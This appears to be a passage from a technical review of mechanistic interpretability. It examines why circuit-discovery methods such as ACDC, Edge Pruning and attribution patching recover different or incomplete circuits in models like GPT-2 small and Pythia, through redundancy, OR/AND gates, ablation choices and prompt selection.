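One possible explanation is that the 96 shared edges are vital to both subgraphs. Chen and colleagues examined one pair layer by layer and found most of the shared edges in the early layers, whose output much of the later network depends on. Another possibility is that B works only when the rest of the network is inactive, because the other remaining edges add signals that drown out B's contribution. Restoring the 96 shared edges but not A's other 1,062 edges would help to separate these explanations, because a recovery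 in accuracy would point to the loss of the shared edges as the cause.

The 46% also results partly from the search. The completeness term rewards a mask for selecting edges whose removal reduces the remainder to guessing, so training pushed the remainder towards 50%. The 46% would be stronger evidence that A contains everything the model uses if the search had not optimised for it.

These results show why it helps to distinguish three properties of a circuit. A circuit is sufficient in isolation if it does the task while everything else is ablated. The model uses a circuit if changing the circuit's activity in the running network changes the output. A circuit is a backup if it does the task when the usual circuit is removed and the rest of the network is still running. A and B are both sufficient in isolation. The removal tests give no sign that either is a backup for the other, since the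 network failed with most of B still present. They do show that the model needs something in A and something in B, but in both cases this could be the 96 edges that A and B share.

Chen and colleagues go further and describe the alternative circuits as "already present and active during standard model operation". The edges are present, and their components produce outputs on every prompt. But a test that sets everything else to zero cannot show that the intact model's answer depends on the edges that distinguish B from A. Testing that would require changing those edges while the rest of the network runs normally.

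### What zero ablation and optimisation can create

Yu and colleagues defend zero ablation as the strictest test of a circuit. If activations outside the circuit are instead replaced with an average, or with values from another prompt, they may still carry information about the original prompt, so a circuit can look sufficient when it relies on information from outside it. Yu and colleagues report that circuits from earlier work, including the hand-built IOI circuit, fall to near-random accuracy when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

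But zero ablation also removes constants that later components may rely on. A and B each keep less than 4% of the network's edges, so their components receive inputs unlike their normal ones. As a result, the hand-built IOI circuit fails the isolation test despite strong evidence for its name-movers, while a chain built on a head that normally opposes the answer mostly passes. This is a good reason not to treat the test as a measure of what the model uses.

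A second risk is that optimisation assembles a new solution from the network's parts instead of finding one that the network already uses. This could happen because the search sets about 32,500 switches, while the final test only compares the probabilities of two names. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with shuffled weights, which has no learned IOI circuit. If the search also found small, accurate subgraphs there, a subgraph's accuracy in isolation would be weak evidence about the trained network.

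Neither risk explains all the variety, because other searches also find different circuits for the same weights. Chen and colleagues repeatedly ran ACDC, which has no trained mask, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. They filled the removed edges with values from corrupted prompts. Only 174 of the 608 edges selected in any run appeared in every run.

Edge Pruning, the mask-training method of Bhaskar and colleagues, also uses values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. They ran it on GPT-2 small with 12 search seeds and compared all 66 pairs of circuits. The circuits were about equally faithful, and most pairs overlapped by 50% to 70%. For two circuits of equal size, this means about 67% to 82% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components are vital and others redundant.

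The overlap depends strongly on what the mask has to reproduce. Edge Pruning normally matches the full model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues also trained it on the answer to the task alone, and the circuits became much less alike:

| Search on IOI in GPT-2 small | Difference between runs | Edges per circuit | Overlap of two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty (Chen and colleagues) | Penalty for reuse | 1,158 and 1,289 | 4.1% |
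| DiscoGP (Chen and colleagues) | Search seed | 897 and 971 | 18.5% |
| Edge Pruning, task answer only (Chen and colleagues) | Search seed | 320 on average | 6.4% for the least similar pair |
| Edge Pruning, whole vocabulary (Chen and colleagues) | Search seed | 499 on average | 34.0% for the least similar pair |
| Edge Pruning, whole vocabulary (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Search seed | About 800 | 50–70% for most pairs |

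Chen and colleagues argue that matching the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary makes the method look more stable than it is, because the mask has to keep edges unrelated to the task. The same numbers also fit a less favourable explanation, that a narrow target allows makeshift circuits that would fail a stricter one. Many circuits can prefer "Mary" to "John", but fewer can also reproduce the strength of the model's preference and its predictions for other words.

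Bhaskar and colleagues also compared the importance of individual edges in the circuit and in the full model. Edges that mattered to the model always mattered to the circuit. Removing some other edges slightly changed the circuit's output but did not change the model's. One explanation they offer is that the full model has backups for these edges, which the circuit lacks.

### The argument from superposition

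Chen and colleagues explain the variety with the distributive dense circuit hypothesis, which holds that a language model contains several faithful circuits with little overlap for any task. They attribute this to superposition, which here means that the contributions of many edges add up in one shared space. Different sets of contributions can then have nearly the same sum.

Their proof assumes that removing edges changes the logits approximately linearly. For a circuit C and a prompt x,

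z_C(x) ≈ z(x) + Σ Jₑ(x)

where z(x) is the full model's logits, Jₑ(x) is the contribution assigned to edge e, and the sum runs over the edges in C. The next step is a counting argument. Suppose that there are E edges, that each circuit keeps s of them, and that no edge changes any score by more than B. Divide the possible sums into cells of width δ. With D scores in total, one for each combination of prompt and output, there are at most

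(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

cells. If there are more possible circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, and their summed contributions differ by at most δ on every score. With enough circuits per cell, some pair will also have little overlap. If the full model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin, small differences in logits leave the answer unchanged.

This does not show that GPT-2 small has such circuits. Two circuits in the same cell are close to each other, but both could be far from the full model, and Chen and colleagues separately assume that the circuits stay close to it. The linear approximation is also doubtful for subgraphs that omit 96% of the edges. The main theorem assumes that two matching sets of edges exist, and they offer the count as justification for that assumption.

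GPT-2 small has too few possible circuits for the proof to guarantee a match on a large set of prompts. The proof treats each head and each MLP as a single edge, so the model has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The formula gives at least 2ᴰ cells. With 156 prompts and one score per prompt, D is 156, and the cells already outnumber the circuits. Dividing the model into more edges would allow more circuits, and matches may exist even without the guarantee, but the hypothesis remains a conjecture for real models.

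### Counting every circuit in a small network

In a small enough network, researchers can check every subgraph, so the search misses no circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to test whether explanations of a network are identifiable, meaning that the accepted criteria single out one explanation. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran each subgraph without the rest of the network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

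For each perfect circuit, they next looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found 45,543 labellings, an average of 536 per circuit. They also started from algorithms and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested one algorithm of each kind by replacing its intermediate values, and the activations of the matching neurons, with those from other inputs. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons so that the network's output always changed as the algorithm predicted, including at least one for each algorithm.

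As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks in the experiment had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

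These circuits were found without training a mask, so the criterion of working in isolation must itself allow many answers. However, the number of working circuits can exceed the number of independent routes. If a network contains one working circuit and ten edges that never affect its answer, then adding any combination of those edges gives another working circuit, for a total of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A follow-up study of small networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, similarly reports that simpler tasks made networks collapse to a single causal pathway while the number of redundant circuits increased. Wider hidden layers also produced more equivalent circuits, and training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly related to uniqueness.

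### Different circuits, the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison in language models, supports the view that many circuits can describe one mechanism. The researchers gave a copying task to five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five words again, and the model has to supply the target. The words came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a control condition that mixed them. With three fresh samples of words per condition in each model, ACDC produced 75 circuits.

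The circuits differed by word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, compared with 38.5% for circuits from separate samples of the same band, a small but statistically reliable gap. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also consistently bigger. Someone who compared only the graphs might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

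Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by taking the edges common to all five conditions and adding the edges unique to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other bands was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the edges' own band. They call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialised but their edges help with every kind of word. A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

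They also showed that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on the prompt's first token. They confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention heads and answering from the table depended on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

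These experiments weaken the argument that a shrinking intersection shows a change in the computation. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. In every model except the smallest, adding the edges common to at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. If several edges can do the same job, different searches will keep different ones, and all of them may drop out of the intersection even though the computation is the same.

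Removing any one of the 75 circuits also reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, although many edges from the other circuits remained. This resembles the result for A and B, but ACDC does not train the rest of the network to fail. Different circuits for the same task therefore cannot always replace one another in the running model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last word with the stream from a prompt in another frequency band. At the most effective layer, every model except the smallest then gave the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. Those layers were late in the network, where the stream may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer the same way for rare and common words, but they could still have computed it along different routes.

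The copying circuits also overlap far more than A and B do, so the result does not settle whether A and B share a mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider three reasons the circuits found might vary: an unstable search, several equally good subgraphs of one mechanism, and separate pathways that each do the task. They find direct support for the first two. Their results are also compatible with separate pathways, but they think demonstrating these would require experiments that ablate several circuits.

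## Why testing one component at a time misses alternative routes

When two routes produce the same answer, researchers who disturb one component at a time may find neither, however precisely they measure each effect. The simplest case has two routes, A and B, that feed one output. In the table below, a route is marked 1 if it carries its value from the original prompt and 0 if it carries its value from the corrupted prompt. An output of 0 means the behaviour is gone.

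| Route A | Route B | Output under OR | Output under AND | Output under addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and denoising from the bottom row. Under OR, noising A or B alone leaves the output at 1, and only noising both destroys the behaviour. Denoising either route restores it. Under AND, noising either route destroys the behaviour, but denoising one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted. Under addition, each route changes the output by 1 in both tests, so both tests detect it.

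Noising the routes one at a time covers only the top three rows. Under OR, the output is 1 in all three, just as it would be if neither route affected the behaviour. More prompts or a more sensitive score cannot separate these two cases, because they differ only in the bottom row, where both routes are noised.

Real OR gates are rarely perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as lossy OR gates, because they usually repair only part of the damage, and what remains is often large enough to notice.

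The table also assumes that neither route's value depends on the other's, which is untrue of an active backup. A backup name-mover contributes little while the name-movers work, so the value that researchers save from the original run contains little of "Mary". Copying this value into the corrupted run should therefore restore little. Denoising is a good test for passive redundancy, but it can miss a backup that responds only to damage.

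### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies philosophers' work on this problem to neural networks. Ablation experiments rest on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so the shattering depends on neither. This is called overdetermination, and it corresponds to an OR gate with both routes active.

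In an example of preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption because the working component somehow cancels the backup's contribution. He argues that ordinary ablation would find the working component but not its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup can fully replace the working component, ablating the working component leaves the output unchanged, and the test finds neither. The three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small come close to this case, and Wang and colleagues found them by measuring their direct effect on the logits.

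In cases of preemption, researchers who have found the working component can start by ablating it and looking for components whose effects grow, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* does. With overdetermination, they may have found neither component, so Mueller concludes that they may need to search over sets of components.

Lewis noted that counterfactual dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Similarly, a large ablation effect shows that the component mattered on those prompts and with that replacement, but a component with a small effect may still have mattered.

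Researchers also cannot safely join dependences into a chain. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one head can change a second head, and the second can change the output, even if the first has no effect on the output. Mueller therefore recommends reading each edge in a recovered graph as a claim about only the two components it connects, unless all the influence of the earlier component has to pass through the later one.

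A search that requires every component to affect the output can leave out the steps that build an important component. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a layer-3 feature (a learned direction in the network's activations) that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it included nothing leading into that feature. When Mueller repeated the search, scoring components by their effect on the feature's activation instead of on the output, he found earlier features that detect particular numbers, then series of numbers, then increasing series. The new graph also contained a feature for numbers in citations, which probably reflects the choice of prompts more than how the model counts.

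Testing one component at a time keeps the search manageable but can miss some routes. Mueller argued that these omissions could bias the overall picture, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. He also acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so each one has a measurable effect.

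### How the order of tests decides which route survives

A greedy search can find one branch of an OR gate even though neither branch matters when tested alone, because the search never restores what it has deleted. ACDC would treat the two routes as follows:

1. It replaces A with its corrupted value. B still produces the output, so the change is below the threshold τ and ACDC deletes A permanently.
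2. It replaces B with its corrupted value. A is already gone, so the output fails and ACDC keeps B.

The recovered graph contains only B. If ACDC had tested B first, the graph would contain only A. With more than two branches, only the last one tested remains in the graph. A network with 20 separate two-branch OR gates would have 2²⁰ (just over a million) equally faithful graphs, and the order of the tests would determine which one ACDC returns.

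The threshold τ also matters when the gate is imperfect. Suppose that removing either branch alone worsens the metric by 0.3 and removing both worsens it by 1. ACDC keeps both branches if τ is 0.2. If τ is 0.5, it deletes the first branch it tests but keeps the second, because removing that one too would worsen the metric by a further 0.7.

Conmy and colleagues let the researcher choose the order in which ACDC visits components. They went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and noticed that the order affected their results in one case. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports more broadly that ACDC's performance depends significantly on whether the order is reversed, random or based on the components' indices. OR gates could also explain some of the variation that Chen,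 Jin and colleagues found when they reordered the heads within each layer, although edges with effects close to the threshold could produce similar variation.

Repeating the search until no more components can be removed can still miss alternative routes. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a greedy algorithm that makes repeated passes through the circuit until any further deletion would make it unfaithful. On an OR gate with branches A and B, it keeps only one of them. The result is minimal because removing the remaining branch would break the circuit, and later passes cannot restore the deleted branch.

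Methods that train a mask do not test edges in sequence, but they penalize larger circuits, so they can also drop an alternative route. Suppose the loss is the distance from the full model's output plus λ for every edge kept. Keeping both branches of an OR gate adds 2λ to the loss and keeping one adds λ, while the distance is the same. For any positive λ, the loss is therefore lower with one branch than with both, and the mask's starting values can determine which branch is dropped. In an imperfect gate, keeping the second branch lowers the loss only if it reduces the distance by more than λ.

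Benchmarks can also favour small circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues criticise MIB for rewarding circuits that perform well with as few components as possible, which presumes that further compression leads to a single essential core. Leaving out a branch is reasonable in a compact account of how the network can do the task, but it is a serious omission for anyone who wants to disable the behaviour, because removing the reported branch would leave the other one working.

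### What a gradient estimate can miss

Attribution patching can miss both branches, because it measures the slope of the score while every other component still has its original value. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, illustrate this with a one-layer toy transformer in which two heads each contribute 1 and the output is

f(A + B) = 1 − max(0, 1 − (A + B))

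This function rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the two heads' outputs goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. With both heads active, the sum is 2, so the slope is zero for each head. Edge attribution patching found neither head, while ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one. With denoising, the sum starts at 0, where the slope is 1, and all three methods found both heads.

Averaging the gradient over intermediate steps, as EAP-IG does, can avoid this failure if both routes change together. As A + B goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so each head scores ½. But each head also scores ½ in the AND gate max(0, A + B − 1), so the average detects both kinds of gate but can't distinguish them.

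This affects how to read a negative result in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models represent the difference between living and non-living things. In each of four models, the researchers removed the smallest EAP-IG circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and ran the search again. The new circuits had almost no faithfulness, which is evidence against a strong, compact backup outside the original circuit. But the original circuits could have contained both branches of an OR gate, in which case removing them would have removed the backup too. The researchers also note that a backup might be spread over many more edges or appear only with different data or a different objective.

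A similar flat region occurs in ordinary attention. An attention head uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If a researcher removes the score of either of the first two positions, softmax moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. Removing both scores reduces the output to 0.

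The gradient vanishes for the same reason. Let aⱼ be the score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the effect on the output z of a small increase in that weight alone. Then

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over all other positions. A higher score for j takes weight from the others, so what matters is the difference between their effects. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same effect, gⱼ − gₖ is zero for each of them, and the remaining terms are small because sₖ is small.

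Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. They searched among the 1% of attention weights with the largest estimated influence and counted a case when the positions holding more than 1% of the attention had nearly equal effects, so the count depends on these cut-offs. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Mueller had found no example of this kind of simultaneous redundancy in large language models. However, it occurs between positions within one head and does not show that whole routes through different heads duplicate one another.

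Their correction flattens the attention weights when computing the gradient, so that positions with different effects also count. This approximates the effect of disturbing several scores together. Combined with two other changes to the gradient, it gave the best average result on one of MIB's two faithfulness measures, 2.13 compared with 1.56 for the better version of EAP-IG. On the other measure, the result was similar to EAP-IG's. The attention correction may not be the main reason for the improvement, because in separate tests on the importance of input words, leaving it out usually made much less difference than leaving out either of the other changes. Edin and colleagues call the correction naive because it assumes that every disturbance affects all the interacting scores.

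A gradient can also miss a component that does have a large effect when tested alone. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, found two common causes of such false negatives in attribution patching:

- Saturation occurs when attention is close to 0 or 100% on the original prompt. Suppose that a key's score is 6 above the combined competition, which gives it 99.75% of the attention, and that the corrupted prompt lowers the score by 12. The gradient predicts a fall of about 3 percentage points, but the attention actually falls by 99.5.
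- Cancellation occurs when a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers nearly offset each other. If they are 1 and −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To correct for saturation, Kramár and colleagues recalculate the attention weights with the replaced query or key and use the gradient only for the steps after that. This takes less computation than two extra forward passes. For one factual prompt pair in Pythia-12B, this correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

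To detect effects that cancel, researchers block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that produces the offsetting effect exposes the other effect. The method needs one backward pass per layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation often depends on the particular prompt pair. The estimates improved most for three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its improvement must have another explanation, such as two indirect effects that offset each other.

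These fixes improve the estimated effect of changing one component, so the method can still miss components in OR gates. Kramár and colleagues count a component as a false negative only if replacing it alone has a large effect. Blocking the compensating layer might produce a high estimate for a component with a perfect backup, but they then replace the highest-ranked components one at a time, which would rule it out.

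Kramár and colleagues' check for remaining false negatives is more promising for finding alternative routes. It replaces random sets of the remaining components and compares the average effect of sets that include a given component with that of sets that don't. Suppose A and B form an OR gate, so either one is enough to preserve the behavior. If each component enters a set with probability p, replacing A does damage only when B is also in the set, so A's estimated effect is p times the damage from replacing both. Kramár and colleagues treat this contribution as a small bias, but for a component in an OR gate it is the only sign that the component matters.

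### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues turn the difference between the two tests into a method for finding complete circuits. They describe a circuit as a set of AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER is the additive case. Two corollaries follow, under the simplifying assumption that each gate feeds the output directly:

- Noising recovers every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, but not every edge of an OR gate. Denoising recovers every edge of an OR or ADDER gate, but not every edge of an AND gate.
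- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains all AND and ADDER edges and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best possible completeness contains all OR and ADDER edges and one edge from each AND gate.

Here, as in DiscoGP, a circuit is complete if the rest of the network fails at the task once the circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues use the term differently. Removing one input disables an AND gate, but an OR gate fails only when all its inputs are removed.

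To recover all the edges, Chen, Yang and colleagues minimise the sum of two distances, averaged over prompt pairs, for a fixed limit on the number of edges:

D(M(x), C(x; x′)) + D(M(x′), C(x′; x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the corrupted one and M is the full model. C(x; x′) is the output when the circuit's edges carry values from x and all other edges carry values from x′. The first distance is the usual test of faithfulness. For the second, the circuit's edges carry corrupted values and all other edges carry the original ones, so the distance is small only if the behaviour stays absent. If the circuit contains A but not B, restoring B brings the behaviour back and increases this distance. To keep it small, the circuit must therefore include both branches of an OR gate.

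In ACDC, the researchers add the changes from the two tests and compare the sum with the threshold. In edge attribution patching, they add the two gradient estimates. In Edge Pruning, optimising both distances together made the gradients interfere, so the researchers train two masks separately and average them.

They tested the approach on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, completing a later year, and making a pronoun agree with its subject. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, at sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges. The difference was largest for edge attribution patching, which should miss every OR edge when it uses only noising.

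The researchers also labelled the edges by comparing separate noising and denoising circuits. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, those found only by denoising are OR edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges. They then removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiving component, 30 times for each receiver, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities. Removing two edges had about the same effect as removing one for AND gates, but a considerably larger effect for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, as expected, but this is weak confirmation because noising had already failed to select those edges.

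In the IOI circuit recovered with ACDC, the AND and OR labels mostly matched the known roles of the heads. OR gates usually joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads of different classes, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. The method had no information about these classes, so the match is reasonable evidence that the labels capture something about the mechanism.

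If missing OR branches make circuits vary between runs, recovering them should make the runs more alike. Chen, Yang and colleagues produced 30 circuits with different search seeds and measured the Hamming distance between them, which is the number of edges present in one circuit but not the other. The combined method reduced the average distance for every task, method and size. These are the reductions for IOI:

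| Edges per circuit | ACDC | Edge attribution patching | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The reductions are modest compared with the largest possible distance, which is 2,000 for two circuits of 1,000 edges with none in common. Even the reduction of 89.6 for Edge Pruning is less than 5% of that. The figures also do not show how much variation remains. For Edge Pruning, averaging two separately trained masks could reduce random variation even if it does not recover OR gates.

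The toy model also implies that the labels can be wrong. With noising, ACDC and Edge Pruning find only one branch of a two-branch OR gate, but with denoising they find both. One branch therefore appears in both circuits and is labeled ADDER, and only the other is labeled OR. The same happens to AND gates with noising and denoising swapped. Comparing the two circuits separates the gates cleanly only for edge attribution patching, which misses both OR edges with noising and both AND edges with denoising.

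The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, many ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges, and if it is much larger, they look like OR edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges against a noising circuit of 100 and found acceptable agreement when the sizes were about equal, so they use similar sizes throughout. But if two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in one must equal the number found only in the other. The method would then report as many AND edges as OR edges regardless of what the network contains, so we can learn little about GPT-2 small from the nearly equal numbers found with ACDC.

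For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those from noising alone, and Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. Their theory predicts this result, because one branch of each OR gate is enough for faithfulness. For edge attribution patching, however, combining the two tests clearly improved faithfulness.

Both tests miss some arrangements. Suppose that the output needs any two of three routes. Noising any one route has no effect because the other two are enough, and denoising any one has no effect because a single route is not enough. A circuit with only two of the routes satisfies even the combined objective, because corrupting those two disables the behaviour and restoring the third does not bring it back.

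## Routes lost through the choice of prompts, units and pruning

Even a search that handled every kind of gate correctly would miss some routes. It cannot find a route that makes no difference on the chosen prompts. It can also miss a route if the corrupted prompt leaves it unchanged, if it shares a component with another route, or if it is too weak to survive pruning.

### Prompts that never use a route

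The IOI circuit has a gap of this kind. In the standard prompts only "John" occurs twice, and the usual account is that the circuit finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the middle of the prompt, so that both names occur twice and the rule gives no answer. In a second variant "Mary" occurs three times, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would pick "John". GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on both variants (see the table for logit differences).

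| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the variants, the original circuit outperformed the full model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. The circuit specifies which word each head works on, and it allows only the second "John" a path into the duplicate-token heads. The test mean-ablates every other path, so these heads never receive the second "Mary", and the circuit always turns attention away from "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attended more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

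Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" added 10 edges to the original 110, and restoring those from the third added another 10, with no new heads. The added edges make the circuit worse at the task but more like the full model, because they lead the S-inhibition heads to suppress "Mary" as well. No search on the standard prompts could have found these edges, since those prompts contain no second "Mary". The full model's preference also depended on word order, with a logit difference of 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Previous-token head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name comes first, may be partly responsible.

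Searches run separately on each prompt find much larger differences. Wu and colleagues scored every edge separately on each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, written from several templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Random variation between prompts would not produce such a clear division. Circuits also depended on the template for indirect object identification (IOI) and for completing a later year, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar work in which IOI circuits for single prompts fell into recurring families.

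Wu and colleagues argue that a circuit covering every phrasing of a task may be unattainable, since a task can be phrased in countless ways, and in their conference abstract they call it impossible. However, overlap only compares edges, and different edges can perform the same computation, as in phantom specialization. A better test is whether one prompt's circuit works on another prompt. In one such test, Wu and colleagues patched in a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, and the model favoured singular ones. They also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, which might be expected to merge duplicate circuits. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing the same parts for unrelated purposes.

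### Averages and majority votes

Most searches average each edge's score over many prompts, which can hide a route that only a few of them use. Suppose route A produces the answer on 90% of prompts and route B on the other 10%, each contributing 2 logits where it is used. Their average scores are 1.8 and 0.2. A search with a threshold of 0.5 drops B, and the remaining circuit keeps 90% of the average score but fails on the 10% of prompts that use B. Averaging can also cancel a route's score completely, if the route raises the score on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the rest. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that edge scores vary strongly between inputs on the later-year task, so this is a practical concern.

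Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much the circuits for single prompts overlap. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest EAP-IG scores, and the task circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. The task circuit contained a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLPs, but only 3.9% when they were single MLP neurons.

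This kind of majority vote excludes any unit that fewer than half of the prompts use, however important it is on those prompts. Under a stricter vote, which required a head or MLP to appear for every prompt, the task circuit covered only 38.5% of each prompt's circuit on average. Ablating the few neurons that did recur did more damage on most tasks than ablating the same number of random neurons. It is unclear how many of the other neurons belong to alternative routes and how many reflect errors in the scores.

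### Units that contain two routes

The higher agreement for heads and MLPs is partly due to their size. Two prompts can use different neurons in the same MLP and still have identical component-level graphs. Li and Subramani found that component circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neuron circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

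If two neurons in one MLP form an OR gate, ablating the whole MLP removes both branches. The effect is large, so the MLP appears in the circuit graph, but the graph doesn't show that it contains two routes. Dividing the network into smaller units can expose both routes, but it also divides each route's effect among more units. If a route is spread over a hundred neurons, the effect of every one of them may fall below the pruning threshold.

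Attention heads can also combine unrelated functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined an early head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776 to each other, and did the same for the pieces of long words. Graphs for these tasks would include the same node even though the tasks use different routes.

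Merging token positions has a similar effect. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, have one edge between two components, whichever word it acts at. Drawing the IOI circuit this way would place the paths from the second "Mary" under edges already present, hiding the gap that Nainani and colleagues found.

A coarse test can also hide missing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared keeping only a circuit's selected edges with keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. The second method raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it kept many connections that the circuits had omitted. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) likewise reports that the overlap between circuits depends on the level of comparison, the pruning threshold and which subgraph researchers report.

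### What the corrupted prompt cancels

A search that compares two prompts cannot detect a route that carries the same values on both. The agreement task of Wu and colleagues pairs "The book on the table" with "The books on the table", so the graph omits a route that makes the model expect a verb, whether singular or plural. A faithfulness test will not reveal the loss, because edges outside the circuit take their values from the corrupted prompt, and for this route those values are the same as the normal ones.

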